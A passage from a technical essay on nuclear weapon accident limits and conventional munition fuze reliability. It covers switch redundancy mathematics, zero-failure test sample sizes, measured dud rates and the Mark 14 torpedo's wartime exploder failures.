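| Bomb after the drop sequence starts, while it could endanger the aircraft | 1 in 1,000 |
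| Missile in flight past friendly troops and populations | 1 in 1,000 or the maximum dud probability, whichever is larger |

*One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a paper by the Sandia engineer Weaver, gives the same figure of one in 10 million for a weapon in storage. The other limits come only from the declassified study. It survives as a poor scan, but an appendix repeats much of the scheme.

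The last row of the table is the decision rule with a cost ratio of one. Once a missile had passed everyone the United States wanted to protect, the Project counted an early explosion as an "operational dud" and included it in the functional reliability. This makes sense only if harm to the people below is given no weight. One proposed weapon of the time had a maximum dud probability of one in 200, so its limit for prematures on that part of the flight would also have been one in 200.

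The limits for ready weapons were much looser because the Project assumed that only a tenth of the stockpile would be ready for use at any time, and it applied the Army's wartime rates to those weapons even in peacetime. Most of the accepted risk therefore came from a small part of the arsenal. The United States has built about 70,000 nuclear weapons since the Second World War, according to *How worried should we be?*, Shapin's (2014) review of Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control*. If all of them had spent their lives in storage, with an accident risk of one in 10 million each, the expected number of accidents would be 0.007. If a tenth of them had been ready for use, with a risk of one in 50,000 each, the expected number for those 7,000 weapons alone would be 0.14, twenty times as much.

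### Are the study's numbers any good?

Later accounts have sometimes presented these limits as estimates of the actual risk. Shapin wrote that initial estimates put the annual chance of an accidental explosion in the United States at one in 100,000 for a hydrogen bomb and one in 125 for an atomic bomb. Those are the rates the Army considered acceptable for weapons over 10 megatons and weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons, respectively. They were based on what the analysts thought the country could bear, and the real risk could have been higher or lower.

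Shapin and Weaver also repeat two more alarming figures from Schlosser, a one in five chance of a hydrogen bomb accident over ten years and a 100 percent chance of an atomic bomb accident. These seem to come from an intermediate step in the study. At ten times the peacetime rates, the chance of an accident over ten years is 18 percent for weapons of 10 to 100 kilotons and over 99 percent for those below 1 kiloton. The Project rejected such odds for the smaller weapons and set stricter limits for them. Even then, it calculated only a 78 percent chance that ready weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons would go ten years without an accident, which seems very low given that the study's opening pages describe such an accident as potentially catastrophic.

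Ten years is also a short time to plan for, and Hellman thought it far too short. At a peacetime rate of 0.008 accidents a year, the chance of at least one explosion of 1 to 10 kilotons is 8 percent over ten years but 33 percent over fifty.

Hellman also suspected that the Army's arithmetic was sloppy. He assumed that the acceptable rates equated expected deaths from nuclear accidents with deaths from natural disasters, which he put at about 500 a year. At the acceptable rate of one accident in 100,000 years, a single weapon of over 10 megatons would have to kill 50 million people, about a third of the US population at the time. But the study describes the peacetime rates as about a tenth of the disaster rates, which lowers the figure to 5 million. The Army's analysts also counted property damage and spread the disasters over six sizes of explosion, so the implied deaths for the largest weapons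 could be lower still. I therefore don't find the rates absurd on this ground.

A deeper problem with the comparison to natural disasters is that, as the study acknowledges, it "neglects public reaction". The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project observed that people tend to treat an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, whereas they would probably blame "irresponsible" soldiers and scientists for a nuclear accident, and political pressure could then curtail the weapons programme. The Project also feared that an enemy might attack during the confusion, or that the United States might mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. An earthquake carries none of these risks, so a nuclear accident that killed the same number of people would be worse. Nuclear accidents would also come on top of natural disasters. Shapin noted that nobody asked the public what it would accept.

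The Project also had doubts about the wartime rates. Enemy action in a full-scale war would cause far more destruction than accidents, so the Project questioned whether a limit based on peacetime safety should apply at all. It suggested that any rate that would not significantly hamper military operations should be acceptable in wartime. That argument is reasonable for a war, but the study then applied the wartime rates to ready weapons in peacetime, reasoning that the country had to accept some risk to be able to retaliate.

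The assumption that only a tenth of the weapons would be ready was also fragile. The Project warned that new ways of operating could invalidate its calculation, and by 1961 Sandia Corporation was reporting that bombers on alert and widely dispersed missiles had greatly increased the weapons' exposure to accidents. If the ready share rose from a tenth to a half and the limit per weapon stayed the same, the expected number of accidents among ready weapons would rise fivefold.

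Human error was the largest unknown. The Project assumed, from limited knowledge and "educated guesses", that people would cause about ten times as many prematures as failing components. It therefore allotted one-tenth of each overall limit to component failure, giving designers a target of one in 100 million for most weapons in storage. According to the study, nobody could yet quantify human error, even roughly. Four years later, Sandia Corporation still called human behaviour the least understood major factor in nuclear safety. If people caused a hundred times as many prematures as components did, a weapon whose components just met their target would have about ten times the overall risk allowed.

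The study's conclusions were not official policy and, according to its publication notice, were meant only to stimulate ideas. Senior officers could be far more confident about safety. Joint Chiefs of Staff papers from early 1958 called the probability of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents. The Pentagon set new criteria in 1968, with separate limits for normal conditions and accidents.

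The share for component failures had to cover the warhead, the missile or aircraft, and the equipment that connected the two. The Project knew too little about their relative risks to divide this one-tenth share among them, so it gave the warhead all of it. If the other two each used as much, component failures would take up three-tenths of the total, but the Project considered this overrun minor compared with the uncertainty in all its other numbers.

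## Dividing the limits among components: how safety features cost reliability

Fuze designers, unlike the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, have to divide their allowance for component failures, because an engineer working on one safety feature needs a limit for it. The functional and safety limits divide differently. Any one feature that stays locked makes the munition a dud, so the features' chances of causing a dud roughly add up. The fuze arms by mistake only if all the features unlock wrongly, so their chances of unlocking wrongly multiply. Each extra feature therefore makes the fuze safer but a little less likely to work.

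### Switches in series and in parallel

A safety feature works like a switch that should stay open until launch and then close. The fuze arms when current can flow through the whole circuit. Let d be the probability that a switch stays open when it should close, which leads to a dud. Let u be the probability that it closes when it should stay open, which is unsafe.

Kaufmann, Grouchko and Cruon (1977), in *Mathematical Models for the Study of the Reliability of Systems*, devoted a chapter to systems with these two opposite failures and analysed each failure separately. A switch that is stuck closed is as good as a working one when the circuit is supposed to close. Similarly, a shell assembled with one lock missing may still explode at its target, so a long record of successful firings can hide an unsafe defect.

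If n switches stand in series, one after another, current flows only when all of them close. If their failures are independent,

P(circuit closes when it should) = (1 − d)ⁿ

P(circuit closes when it should not) = uⁿ

If m switches stand in parallel, side by side, any one of them is enough:

P(circuit closes when it should) = 1 − dᵐ

P(circuit closes when it should not) = 1 − (1 − u)ᵐ, or about m × u when u is small

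Suppose each switch closes 99 percent of the time when it should and 1 percent of the time when it should not. Three in series work 0.99³ = 97.0 percent of the time and close wrongly once in a million. If 3 percent duds is too many, a designer can put a second chain of three in parallel with the first. A dud then occurs only if both chains fail, which happens 0.0297² = 0.09 percent of the time. But either chain can close wrongly, so the probability of an unsafe closure doubles to two in a million.

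| Arrangement | Switches | Closes when it should | Closes when it should not, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 | 99% | 10,000 |
| Three in series | 3 | 97.0% | 1 |
| Two chains of three, side by side | 6 | 99.91% | 2 |
| Three side-by-side pairs, in series | 6 | 99.97% | 7.9 |
| Two chains of four, side by side | 8 | 99.84% | 0.02 |

The third and fourth rows use the same six switches. Doubling each switch separately gives fewer duds than doubling the whole chain, because one good switch in each pair is enough. It also makes the circuit about four times as likely to be completed wrongly, because wrongful closures in different pairs can combine.

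### What each safety feature has to achieve

Kunstmann used these formulas in 2006 to calculate how good each safety feature in a submunition has to be. A Pentagon policy of January 2001 required future submunitions to function at least 99 percent of the time. For ships, the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board in 2004 required a probability of less than one in a million for either an accidental release of submunitions from their carrier or arming after such a release. Kunstmann used the limit on arming and assumed the accidental release had already happened.

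In a fuze with three features, each feature must unlock properly with a probability of at least 0.99^(1/3) = 0.9967 and may unlock wrongly with a probability of at most 0.000001^(1/3) = 0.01. Each feature may therefore unlock wrongly 10 times in 1,000 but fail to unlock properly only about 3 times in 1,000, even though the safety limit for the whole fuze is 10,000 times stricter than the functional one.

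Kunstmann then considered a submunition with two complete fuzes, either of which could set it off. Each fuze now needs to work only 90 percent of the time, because 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. But each may arm wrongly only once in two million, since either could do so. His results, rounded here, assume that all features in a fuze are equally good.

| Features in each fuze | Must unlock when it should: one fuze | Must unlock when it should: two fuzes | Must stay locked when it should: one fuze | Must stay locked when it should: two fuzes |
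|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9900 | 0.9000 | 0.999999 | 0.9999995 |
| 2 | 0.9950 | 0.9487 | 0.9990 | 0.9993 |
| 3 | 0.9967 | 0.9655 | 0.9900 | 0.9921 |
| 4 | 0.9975 | 0.9740 | 0.9684 | 0.9734 |
| 5 | 0.9980 | 0.9791 | 0.9369 | 0.9451 |

With three features in each fuze, adding a second fuze raises the permitted rate of failures to unlock from 3.3 to 34.5 per thousand, while lowering the permitted rate of wrongful unlocking only from 10 to 7.9 per thousand. The features must therefore be about a fifth safer, but they can fail to unlock ten times as often. Kunstmann concluded that two fuzes with three features each would meet both requirements with parts that are easier to obtain.

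The first few extra features provide most of the safety benefit. With a second feature, the allowable rate of wrongful unlocking for each feature rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and with a third it rises to one in a hundred. A fifth feature only doubles the rate allowed with four. The features can also have different rates. Three that unlock wrongly once in 10, once in 100 and once in 1,000 times still have a combined rate of one in a million.

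Kunstmann set the probability of every other event in his model to one. This is cautious for safety, because it assumes that the accidental release has happened and only the features prevent arming, but generous for function, because it assumes that the target sensor and everything else in the munition always work. If those other parts together work 99.5 percent of the time, each of the three features in a single fuze may fail to unlock only 1.7 times in a thousand, half of Kunstmann's allowance. With two fuzes that each have their own copy of those parts, the allowance falls only from 34.5 to 32.9 per thousand. The second fuze does not compensate for the failure of a part that both share, such as the main charge.

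The one-in-a-million limit also applies to each submunition separately, but an accident may release many. If a rocket released 500 of them aboard ship, the chance that at least one would arm could be as high as one in 2,000.

### The Navy's objection to a more reliable submunition

When Kunstmann wrote, the Army was trying to reach 99 percent by adding a self-destruct feature to existing fuzes, so that a submunition would explode later if it failed to explode on impact. The Navy's board warned that this put ships at greater risk because submunitions would now "reliably function regardless of how they are expelled from the carrier munition", whether on purpose or by accident.

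In terms of switches, a backup is a second path in parallel with the original. If the backup needs only the submunition's release to close, it will also close after almost every accidental release. Its u is then close to one, and extra copies can only increase the danger. The board was therefore objecting to a much more serious problem than the doubling from one to two in a million in the earlier example.

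Kunstmann's second fuze avoids this problem only if its features stay locked 99.2 percent of the time after an accidental release. His table gives the required performance but no measurements. If the jolt or motion of an accidental release resembles that of an intended one, a feature that senses it may unlock nearly every time. A designer would then need features that respond to something the accident does not reproduce.

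### How many switches are too many

Engineers and mathematicians had studied this problem for telephone and computer circuits half a century earlier. *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (Moore and Shannon, 1956) showed that enough relays, which are electrically operated switches, can be arranged into a circuit as reliable as anyone wants, however unreliable the relays are. *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?* (Drăgoi, Cowell and colleagues) reports that this method needs 100 to 1,000 times less duplication than John von Neumann's earlier one, which duplicated logic gates.

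The method works with very poor switches, but they have to respond at least slightly to the command. If a switch is equally likely to close whether or not it should, any circuit of such switches is also equally likely to close in both cases. Drăgoi and colleagues' claim that the method works even with "absolutely random switching devices" therefore can't be literally true. Veselý's *Arbitrarily reliable systems with two dual modes of failure* (1994) gives the exact condition for parts that differ from one another.

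Kaufmann and colleagues found that adding a second switch, in series or in parallel, does not change the total probability of the two errors when d and u are equal. If both are 1 percent, one switch has a total error of 2 percent. Two in series have 1.99 percent duds and 0.01 percent wrongful closures, which also total 2 percent. In parallel, the two figures are reversed. The second switch helps only if one kind of error is more common or more harmful than the other.

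Adding parts can sometimes reduce both errors at once. If the circuit has a third switch and closes when any two of the three close, it works 99.97 percent of the time and closes wrongly 0.03 percent of the time. That is still about 300 wrongful closures per million, far too many for a fuze.

Adding more and more parallel chains eventually makes matters worse. Gell, Okuno and Shinofuji (1976) credited Barlow, Hunter and Proschan, who published their work in 1963, with finding the best number of redundant units when units can fail in two ways. For chains of n switches, Kaufmann and colleagues gave a formula from Barlow and Proschan's later book:

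m₀ = n × log[(1 − d) / u] / log[(1 − uⁿ) / (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ)]

If both errors count equally, the best number of chains is m₀ rounded down, plus one. For chains of three switches with both error rates at 1 percent, m₀ is 3.92, so four chains are best. The table shows why, and how the result changes if a wrongful closure is as bad as 2,000 duds, as in the earlier example of the 100,000 shells. It assumes that each circuit has one occasion to close and one to stay open.

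| Chains of three | Duds per million | Wrongful closures per million | Total loss if both count equally | Total loss if a wrongful closure counts as 2,000 duds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,701 | 1 | 29,702 | 31,701 |
| 2 | 882 | 2 | 884 | 4,882 |
| 3 | 26 | 3 | 29 | 6,026 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4 | 4.8 | 8,001 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 5 | 5.02 | 10,000 |

The second chain prevents nearly 29,000 duds per million, but the fourth prevents only about 25, and each chain adds one wrongful closure per million. With the heavier penalty, the best number of chains falls from four to two. If a wrongful closure were worse than about 29,000 duds, even the second chain would do more harm than good. *Optimal design of parallel-series systems with competing failure modes* (Pham, 1992) extended the calculation to errors with different penalties.

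Fuze standards set a fixed limit on unsafe failure rather than weighing it against duds. *Linear programming and reliability multicomponent systems* poses a matching problem, which is to minimise the probability of one kind of failure while keeping the other below a limit. If the limit is one in a million, two chains of three switches exceed it however few duds they produce, while two chains of four meet it easily.

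A voting rule can meet both limits with fewer switches. If any four out of five have to close, the circuit works 99.90 percent of the time and closes wrongly once in 20 million times. Sah (1990), in *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, derived the best number of votes to require. Let W be the cost of a wrongful closure relative to a dud, multiplied by the odds that the circuit should stay open. This is the right-hand side of the decision rule for firing in the previous section. The best number is then the smallest whole number at or above

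K = (log W + n × log[(1 − u) / d]) / log[(1 − d)(1 − u) / (d × u)]

With three switches and 1 percent error rates, requiring all three to close is best once W exceeds 99. With five such switches, requiring four to close is best at W = 2,000, and requiring all five becomes best only when W reaches about 970,000. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error* treats relay circuits and juries as versions of one problem. A jury that must be unanimous resembles switches in series, since one doubtful juror can prevent a conviction.

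Real fuzes gain less from voting than this suggests. Some part has to combine the votes, and if it can arm the fuze by itself, it is a single point of failure that the formula leaves out. A four-out-of-five rule also permits arming when one of the expected signs of launch is missing, which a safety reviewer may not accept.

### When better parts improve both numbers

All these calculations assume that the quality of the switches is fixed. The trade-off holds under that assumption, but a designer can also look for better switches. A cleaner contact or more careful assembly can reduce d without affecting u, or reduce both. Lyons (1962), writing about digital computers, proposed redundancy as a supplement to the two older principles of using the most reliable components and keeping the design as simple as the task allows.

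A safety feature's most important property is how well it distinguishes a real launch from everything else. Suppose the feature unlocks when some reading exceeds a threshold, and that readings from rough handling and from launches follow bell curves of the same width, with a higher average for launches. Raising the threshold makes wrongful unlocking rarer but duds more common. If the averages are 4.65 standard deviations apart, the designer can hold each error to 1 percent. Cutting failures to unlock to the 0.33 percent that Kunstmann requires for a single fuze with three features means lowering the threshold, which raises wrongful unlocking to 2.6 percent. A fuze with three such features in series would arm wrongly about 18 times in a million.

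Moving the averages farther apart reduces both errors. A single fuze with three features just meets both requirements at a separation of 5.04 standard deviations. At 6, with the threshold halfway between the averages, each error falls to 0.13 percent, and the three features together work 99.6 percent of the time and arm wrongly about twice in a billion times. Adding Kunstmann's second fuze reduces the necessary separation to 4.23, while adding a fourth feature to a single fuze reduces it to 4.66. Designers can use these figures to compare the price of better sensing with the price of more hardware. Actual readings may not follow bell curves this far from the average, so confirming the exact figures would require data from real launches and accidents.

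Kunstmann similarly distinguished avoiding faults through better components from tolerating them through extra ones. He noted that high quality usually costs more, and that very high quality is hard to achieve and to demonstrate. He suggested making the two fuzes as microelectromechanical systems, which are tiny moving parts manufactured much like computer chips. Extra features would then add little to the cost and need no assembly, but the features would be no better at distinguishing a launch from an accident.

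### One event that closes every switch

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. PTC's *Product Rule*, from a reliability software company's guide, gives the example of two equally strong parts under the same load. A load that breaks one will probably break the other, so the pair is hardly more reliable than a single part. In Kunstmann's model, a feature can unlock wrongly in three ways: a worker assembles it badly, the surroundings activate it, or its lock breaks. A bad production run or a hard impact could wrongly unlock several features at once.

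Suppose again that each of three switches closes wrongly 1 percent of the time, but that one in a hundred of those closures comes from an event that closes all three. Such an event has a probability of 0.0001. The rest of the time, each switch closes wrongly by itself with a probability of about 0.0099, so

P(all three close wrongly) = 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.0099³ ≈ 0.000101

The result is 101 in a million, about a hundred times the limit, even though 99 percent of each switch's wrongful closures are still independent. Testing the switches one at a time would show the same 1 percent rate of wrongful closure as before.

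Adding more switches of the same kind hardly helps. With six in series, multiplying the individual probabilities gives one wrongful closure in a trillion. But if the shared event closes all six, the actual figure is still about 100 in a million, compared with 101 for three switches. The probability that the circuit works falls from about 97 percent to 94 percent, so the three extra switches double the number of duds and add almost no safety. To meet the limit, the shared event must be rarer than one in a million, so it can cause fewer than one in 10,000 of each switch's wrongful closures. A later section on the argument for safety covers the evidence that designers offer for such a low figure.

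A nuclear reactor safety report held by NIST, the US standards institute, notes that most reliability analyses of redundant systems leave out these shared failures. It proposes criteria for deciding whether the effects of these failures are small enough to ignore or make the calculations "meaningless".

When components tend to fail together, a single chain is more likely to work, but less safe, than it would be if failures were independent. If three switches in series each closed 99 percent of the time, and whenever one failed to close the others did too, the chain would work 99 percent of the time, rather than the 97 percent that multiplication gives.

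The assumption of independence also makes the functional figure for Kunstmann's pair of fuzes too high. Each fuze fails to work 10 percent of the time, and the pair reaches 99 percent only if those failures are independent. If a tenth of each fuze's failures come from a defect that affects both, perhaps because the same machine made them, the probability that both fail is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0909² = 1.8 percent. The submunition would then work 98.2 percent of the time and fall short of the Pentagon's requirement.

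## Testing how often a munition works

An army can find out whether a type of shell works 99 percent of the time by firing a few hundred and counting the duds. Firing destroys the shells, so the army can test only a sample and has to infer from it how the rest will behave.

### How many rounds to fire

Let R be the probability that a round works. If rounds work or fail independently, the probability that n rounds in a row all work is Rⁿ. If each round has a 95 percent chance of working, the chance that ten in a row all work is 60 percent, so ten firings without a dud are weak evidence that the rounds are more reliable than that. The chance that 45 in a row all work is only 10 percent.

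Testers usually start from the confidence they want, C, and choose n so that a munition with reliability R would pass with a probability of only 1 − C:

Rⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of rounds:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For a reliability of 95 percent at 90 percent confidence, n = −2.303 / −0.0513 = 44.9, so the testers need 45 rounds without a failure. For 99 percent reliability, n = −2.303 / −0.01005 = 229.1, so they need 230. For 99.9 percent they need 2,302. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a million would take about 2.3 million rounds, so engineers have to argue for safety by other means. Raising the confidence level adds fewer rounds than raising the reliability requirement. Going from 90 to 99 percent confidence only doubles the first sample, from 45 rounds to 90.

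The formula is common in other fields. *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023) applies it to parts of artificial heart valves. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) mentions an engineering study that used 14 runs to show 90 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence. The formula requires 22 runs. Fourteen runs without a failure would give only 77 percent confidence, so using the smaller number would require some further assumption.

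*Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (Benedict, 1968), a report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists several ways to describe five firings without a failure. The firings show 90 percent reliability at 41 percent confidence, 80 percent reliability at 67 percent confidence, or 50 percent reliability at 97 percent confidence. All of these are correct, but someone selling the item would choose a different one from someone who doubted it.

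Ninety percent confidence means that a shell below the required reliability would have failed the test at least nine times in ten. This differs from a 90 percent chance that the shell is good enough, which can be calculated only by assuming how common bad shells were before the test. Benedict did this calculation for a product with no history, assuming that every reliability from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the test. After n firings without a failure, the probability that the true reliability is at least R is then 1 − Rⁿ⁺¹. After 45 such firings, the probability that the reliability is at least 95 percent is 90.6 percent, close to the 90.1 percent confidence from the original formula.

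Benedict also explained why pass-or-fail testing suited armies but was difficult for spacecraft builders. A reliability of perhaps 95 percent might do for a military cartridge, because factories make cartridges in long runs and an army can recall them. The same cartridge in a spacecraft might need 99.9 percent, and demonstrating that takes about 1,200 firings even at 70 percent confidence. Engineers need only about six samples if they measure how strongly each one performs and assume that the measurements follow a particular curve. Benedict warned that extending such a curve to very rare failures could be "grossly misleading".

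### When some rounds fail

A zero-failure test uses the fewest rounds, but it often rejects good munitions. A shell that works 99 percent of the time, far better than a requirement of 95 percent, still has a 36 percent chance of producing at least one dud in 45 firings. Testers can avoid this by firing more rounds and allowing some failures. If they allow f failures, they need the smallest n for which

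P(f or fewer failures in n rounds, if the reliability is R) ≤ 1 − C

The binomial distribution gives this probability. The table shows the results at 90 percent confidence.

| Failures allowed | Rounds needed to show 95% | Rounds needed to show 99% | Chance that a 99% reliable shell passes the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 230 | 64% |
| 1 | 77 | 388 | 82% |
| 2 | 105 | 531 | 91% |
| 3 | 132 | 667 | 96% |

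All four tests for 95 percent protect the army about equally well against accepting a bad shell, but the longer ones are much less likely to reject a manufacturer's good shell. DOT&E's *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, calls the chance of accepting a bad system "consumer risk" and the chance of rejecting a good one "producer risk". The office sets no default for either and expects each programme to justify its choice.

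Testers have to choose the number of allowed failures before they start. If a 45-round test allows no duds and one turns up, they can't discard the result and fire another 45. A shell that is only 95 percent reliable has about a 10 percent chance of passing one such test, but a 27 percent chance of passing at least one of three. One dud in 45 rounds gives a best estimate of 44/45, or about 98 percent, reliability, but at 90 percent confidence it shows only that the shell is at least about 91.6 percent reliable.

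### New lots and old stockpiles

Factories make munitions in lots, and the buyer fires a sample from each lot before accepting it. According to Benedict, engineers at Western Electric and Bell Telephone developed this sampling method in the 1920s for a similar problem. They knew from earlier shipments what quality was practical and wanted to catch the occasional bad shipment.

The sample has to represent the rounds the army will use. Suppose one lot in twenty is all duds and the rest are perfect, so 95 percent of all shells work. Testers who draw 45 shells at random from the whole stock have a 90 percent chance of finding a dud, but if they take all 45 from one lot, the chance falls to 5 percent and the formula no longer applies to the stock as a whole.

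A production lot that passes may spend decades in storage, so surveillance tests check whether it still works. Saito (2020), in *JMC's Behind-the-Scene Heroes Ensure Quality Munitions through the Ammunition Stockpile Reliability Program*, described how the US Army takes samples from stockpiles around the world, inspects them and fires them under high-speed cameras and radar. Engineers found that one 120 mm tank round had become less accurate at −32 and 49 degrees Celsius, and the Army modified the stockpile. Testing at mild temperatures might not have revealed the problem, and counting duds would not have, because the rounds still fired.

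Acceptance tests and surveillance tests therefore measure different things, and an army needs both. A lot can leave the factory at 99 percent reliability and fall to 90 percent in a hot depot, while a surveillance result for old shells is weak evidence about a factory that has since changed its process. Australia's *Discussions on Improving Munition Reliability* (2005), a paper for UN talks on unexploded munitions, recommended regular firings throughout storage. It estimated that testing each new lot to a "98-99% level of confidence", with more rejected lots and scrap, could raise annual costs by 10 to 50 percent. That phrase could refer to statistical confidence or to reliability, and the two affect sample size differently. A test for 95 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence needs twice the sample if the confidence is raised to 99 percent, but five times the sample if the reliability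 is raised to 99 percent instead.

### Measured dud rates

The most useful public figures for ordinary US shells come from surveillance firings. Dauphin and Doyle compiled the dud rates in 2000 for the Army's Defense Ammunition Center. Pennington, Brannon and colleagues (2002) used them in *Distribution and Fate of Energetics on DoD Test and Training Ranges* to estimate how much explosive was left on firing ranges. The intervals in the table are calculated from the sample sizes, assuming the rounds are independent.

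| Round | Number tested | Duds | 95% interval for the dud rate | Partial explosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 mm artillery | 6,216 | 2.75% | 2.4–3.2% | 0.02% |
| 105 mm artillery | 10,003 | 4.39% | 4.0–4.8% | 0.07% |
| 81 mm mortar | 9,122 | 2.16% | 1.9–2.5% | 0.22% |
| 107 mm mortar | 1,518 | 2.24% | 1.6–3.1% | 0.02% |

With thousands of rounds, chance alone can't explain the gap between the 105 mm and 155 mm shells. *Munitions System Reliability* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, gives 95 to 99 percent as typical for conventional munitions, and all four types fall within or close to those figures. Even these rates leave many duds on a busy range. At Fort Lewis, Washington, 105 mm howitzers fired 7,458 shells in the first seven months of 2000, which would have left about 327 duds at a dud rate of 4.39 percent.

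An older and much larger set of records gives higher rates. In *Procedures for Determining Integrity of UXO and Explosives Soil Contamination*, Brannon, Jenkins and colleagues (2000) cited a search of records from Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland that covered 2.34 million rounds fired between 1918 and 1997. The dud rates were 3.6 percent for 75 mm shells, 6.9 percent for 105 mm and 4.7 percent for 155 mm. Despite its size, the sample isn't necessarily a better guide to a modern shell, because it mixes 79 years of designs and because armies use proving grounds to test weapons that may not work yet. Brannon and colleagues recommended the averages only for rough screening.

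Newer figures exist but aren't public. Siegel (2005), in *Dud rate database*, circulated a notice about a Pentagon database that opened in June 2004 with more than 1.1 million records, for use only by Defense Department staff and contractors. The database's definition of a dud can include a round that failed to fire and never left the weapon. Such a round counts against reliability but leaves nothing in the target area, so it would have to be subtracted from any estimate of unexploded shells there.

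A figure from the war in Ukraine shows how much a reported failure rate depends on who counts the failures. In 2024 Kyiv told Prague about problems with roughly 0.05 percent of nearly 35,000 shells supplied through a Czech-led programme, or about 17 shells, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Small percentage of artillery shells from Czech-led initiative malfunction*. This is probably not a dud rate, though if it were, it would be some fifty times lower than that of American 155 mm shells. Some of the shells exploded early, injuring people and damaging guns. Gun crews notice an early explosion at once, but they may never learn that a shell failed to explode many kilometres away. If all 17 shells exploded early, the rate of premature explosions would be about 500 per million, which is very bad.

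### From the test range to combat

The Defense Science Board's task force tried to determine how often US munitions failed in combat and concluded that nobody could determine it. The task force found no systematic method for measuring the failure rate, and the available data were inconsistent, largely anecdotal and often from questionable sources.

The armed forces did not routinely record where duds lay, so the task force recommended a shared database of what they had fired and where. Without such records, impressions of a munition's reliability depend on who finds its duds, since thousands in a desert may go unnoticed but a few in a town can make a good munition look unreliable.

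The task force considered the Pentagon's own tests accurate for the test conditions, but those conditions were favorable. Surveillance tests normally took place on ground such as desert hardpan, a hard, dry soil on which impact fuzes work well. In combat, munitions may be older or badly stored, may be released at unusual angles, speeds or heights, and may land in mud, snow or trees. Australia added that armies were operating in harsher climates than they had tested their weapons for.

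Firing more test rounds on hard ground does not show how often a shell will work in mud. Suppose a shell works 99 percent of the time on hard ground and 90 percent of the time in mud. Firing 10,000 rounds in the desert would measure the 99 percent rate very precisely, but if half the shells in a war landed in mud, only 94.5 percent would work. The dud rate would be 5.5 percent, more than five times the 1 percent seen in testing. Similar gaps appear for submunitions. Human Rights Watch contrasted test failure rates of mostly 2 to 6 percent with much higher figures in other Pentagon documents.

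One remedy is to test in mud as well, and the task force recommended testing in a much broader range of conditions. This is expensive, because showing 99 percent reliability separately in each of five environments takes 1,150 firings without a failure instead of 230. DOT&E's guidance allows testers to draw on earlier tests to save rounds, but warns against simply pooling and averaging the results. The analysis has to account for each test's conditions.

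### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, whose fuze it had barely tested. The fuze, which the Navy called an exploder, was supposed to detect a ship's magnetic field and detonate the warhead beneath the hull, breaking the keel. It could also detonate the warhead on contact.

The Navy began secretly developing the magnetic exploder in 1922 and first tried it on 26 May 1926, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Its engineers fired two torpedoes at an old submarine. One passed underneath without exploding, and the other blew the submarine in two. WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo* describes these as the only live-fire tests. One success in two firings shows, at 90 percent confidence, only that a weapon works more than 5 percent of the time. Two successes would have raised that figure to only 32 percent.

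The Navy then discovered the faults one after another in wartime. In August 1942 it acknowledged that the torpedo ran about three metres too deep, according to NavWeaps. The magnetic exploder also tended to go off too soon, and in June 1943 the Navy ordered crews to disable it. Many captains had already been disabling it once they were out of sight of land, which must have made it harder for anyone ashore to judge from patrol results how well the official configuration worked.

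The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* recounts that disabling the magnetic exploder stopped the premature explosions but revealed that the contact exploder was faulty too. The earlier faults had hidden this one because a torpedo that explodes early or passes under a ship never tests its contact exploder. Suppose that, of 100 well-aimed torpedoes, 40 explode early and 60 hit, and that the contact exploder fails in half of all hits. The crews see 30 duds. Once the early explosions are fixed, all 100 torpedoes hit and the crews see 50 duds, although the contact exploder is no worse. The number that explode against a ship also rises from 30 to 50. The contact exploder's own failure rate is its duds divided by the number of hits, not by the number of torpedoes fired.

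Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit of the submarine Tinosa brought back convincing evidence of the contact fault from a patrol. Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, then had torpedoes fired into cliffs and ordered drop tests. These confirmed that the exploder was defective and more likely to fail when a torpedo struck at 90 degrees, the kind of hit captains had been trying for. Until the Navy fixed the exploder in September 1943, captains did better by aiming for a glancing blow. The desert tests had overstated munitions' reliability by using ideal conditions, but the supposedly ideal hit made the Mark 14 more likely to fail, so testers can't assume they know in advance which conditions are difficult.

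### The demand for 100 percent

Precision weapons made each dud matter more. *High Reliability Weapons System*, a 2006 US Navy briefing by Hole, compared a strike on 16 aim points in the 1991 Gulf War, which took 128 unguided bombs, with a later strike that took 16 guided bombs. One dud among eight bombs at an aim point was easy to overlook, but with one bomb per target, a dud left the target standing and troops under fire. The enemy could also turn the dud into a roadside bomb.

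The two main US bomb fuzes worked about 95 percent of the time in combat, and commanders told the Navy this was unacceptable. Lieutenant General Walter Buchanan of the Air Force wanted everything to "work first time, every time". Hole put the current requirement at 100 percent but calculated that the Navy had paid for 93 percent at best. That figure could fall to 77 percent if crews set the fuze controls correctly only 85 percent of the time, the lower end of his range.

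No sample can show that a munition is 100 percent reliable. If R = 1, ln(R) is zero and the formula gives an infinite number of rounds. A thousand firings without a dud show a reliability of at least 99.77 percent at 90 percent confidence, and ten thousand show at least 99.977 percent. A single dud proves that the reliability is below 100 percent. Commanders can reasonably want every bomb to work, but testers can check a contract's requirement only if it specifies a lower figure and a confidence level.

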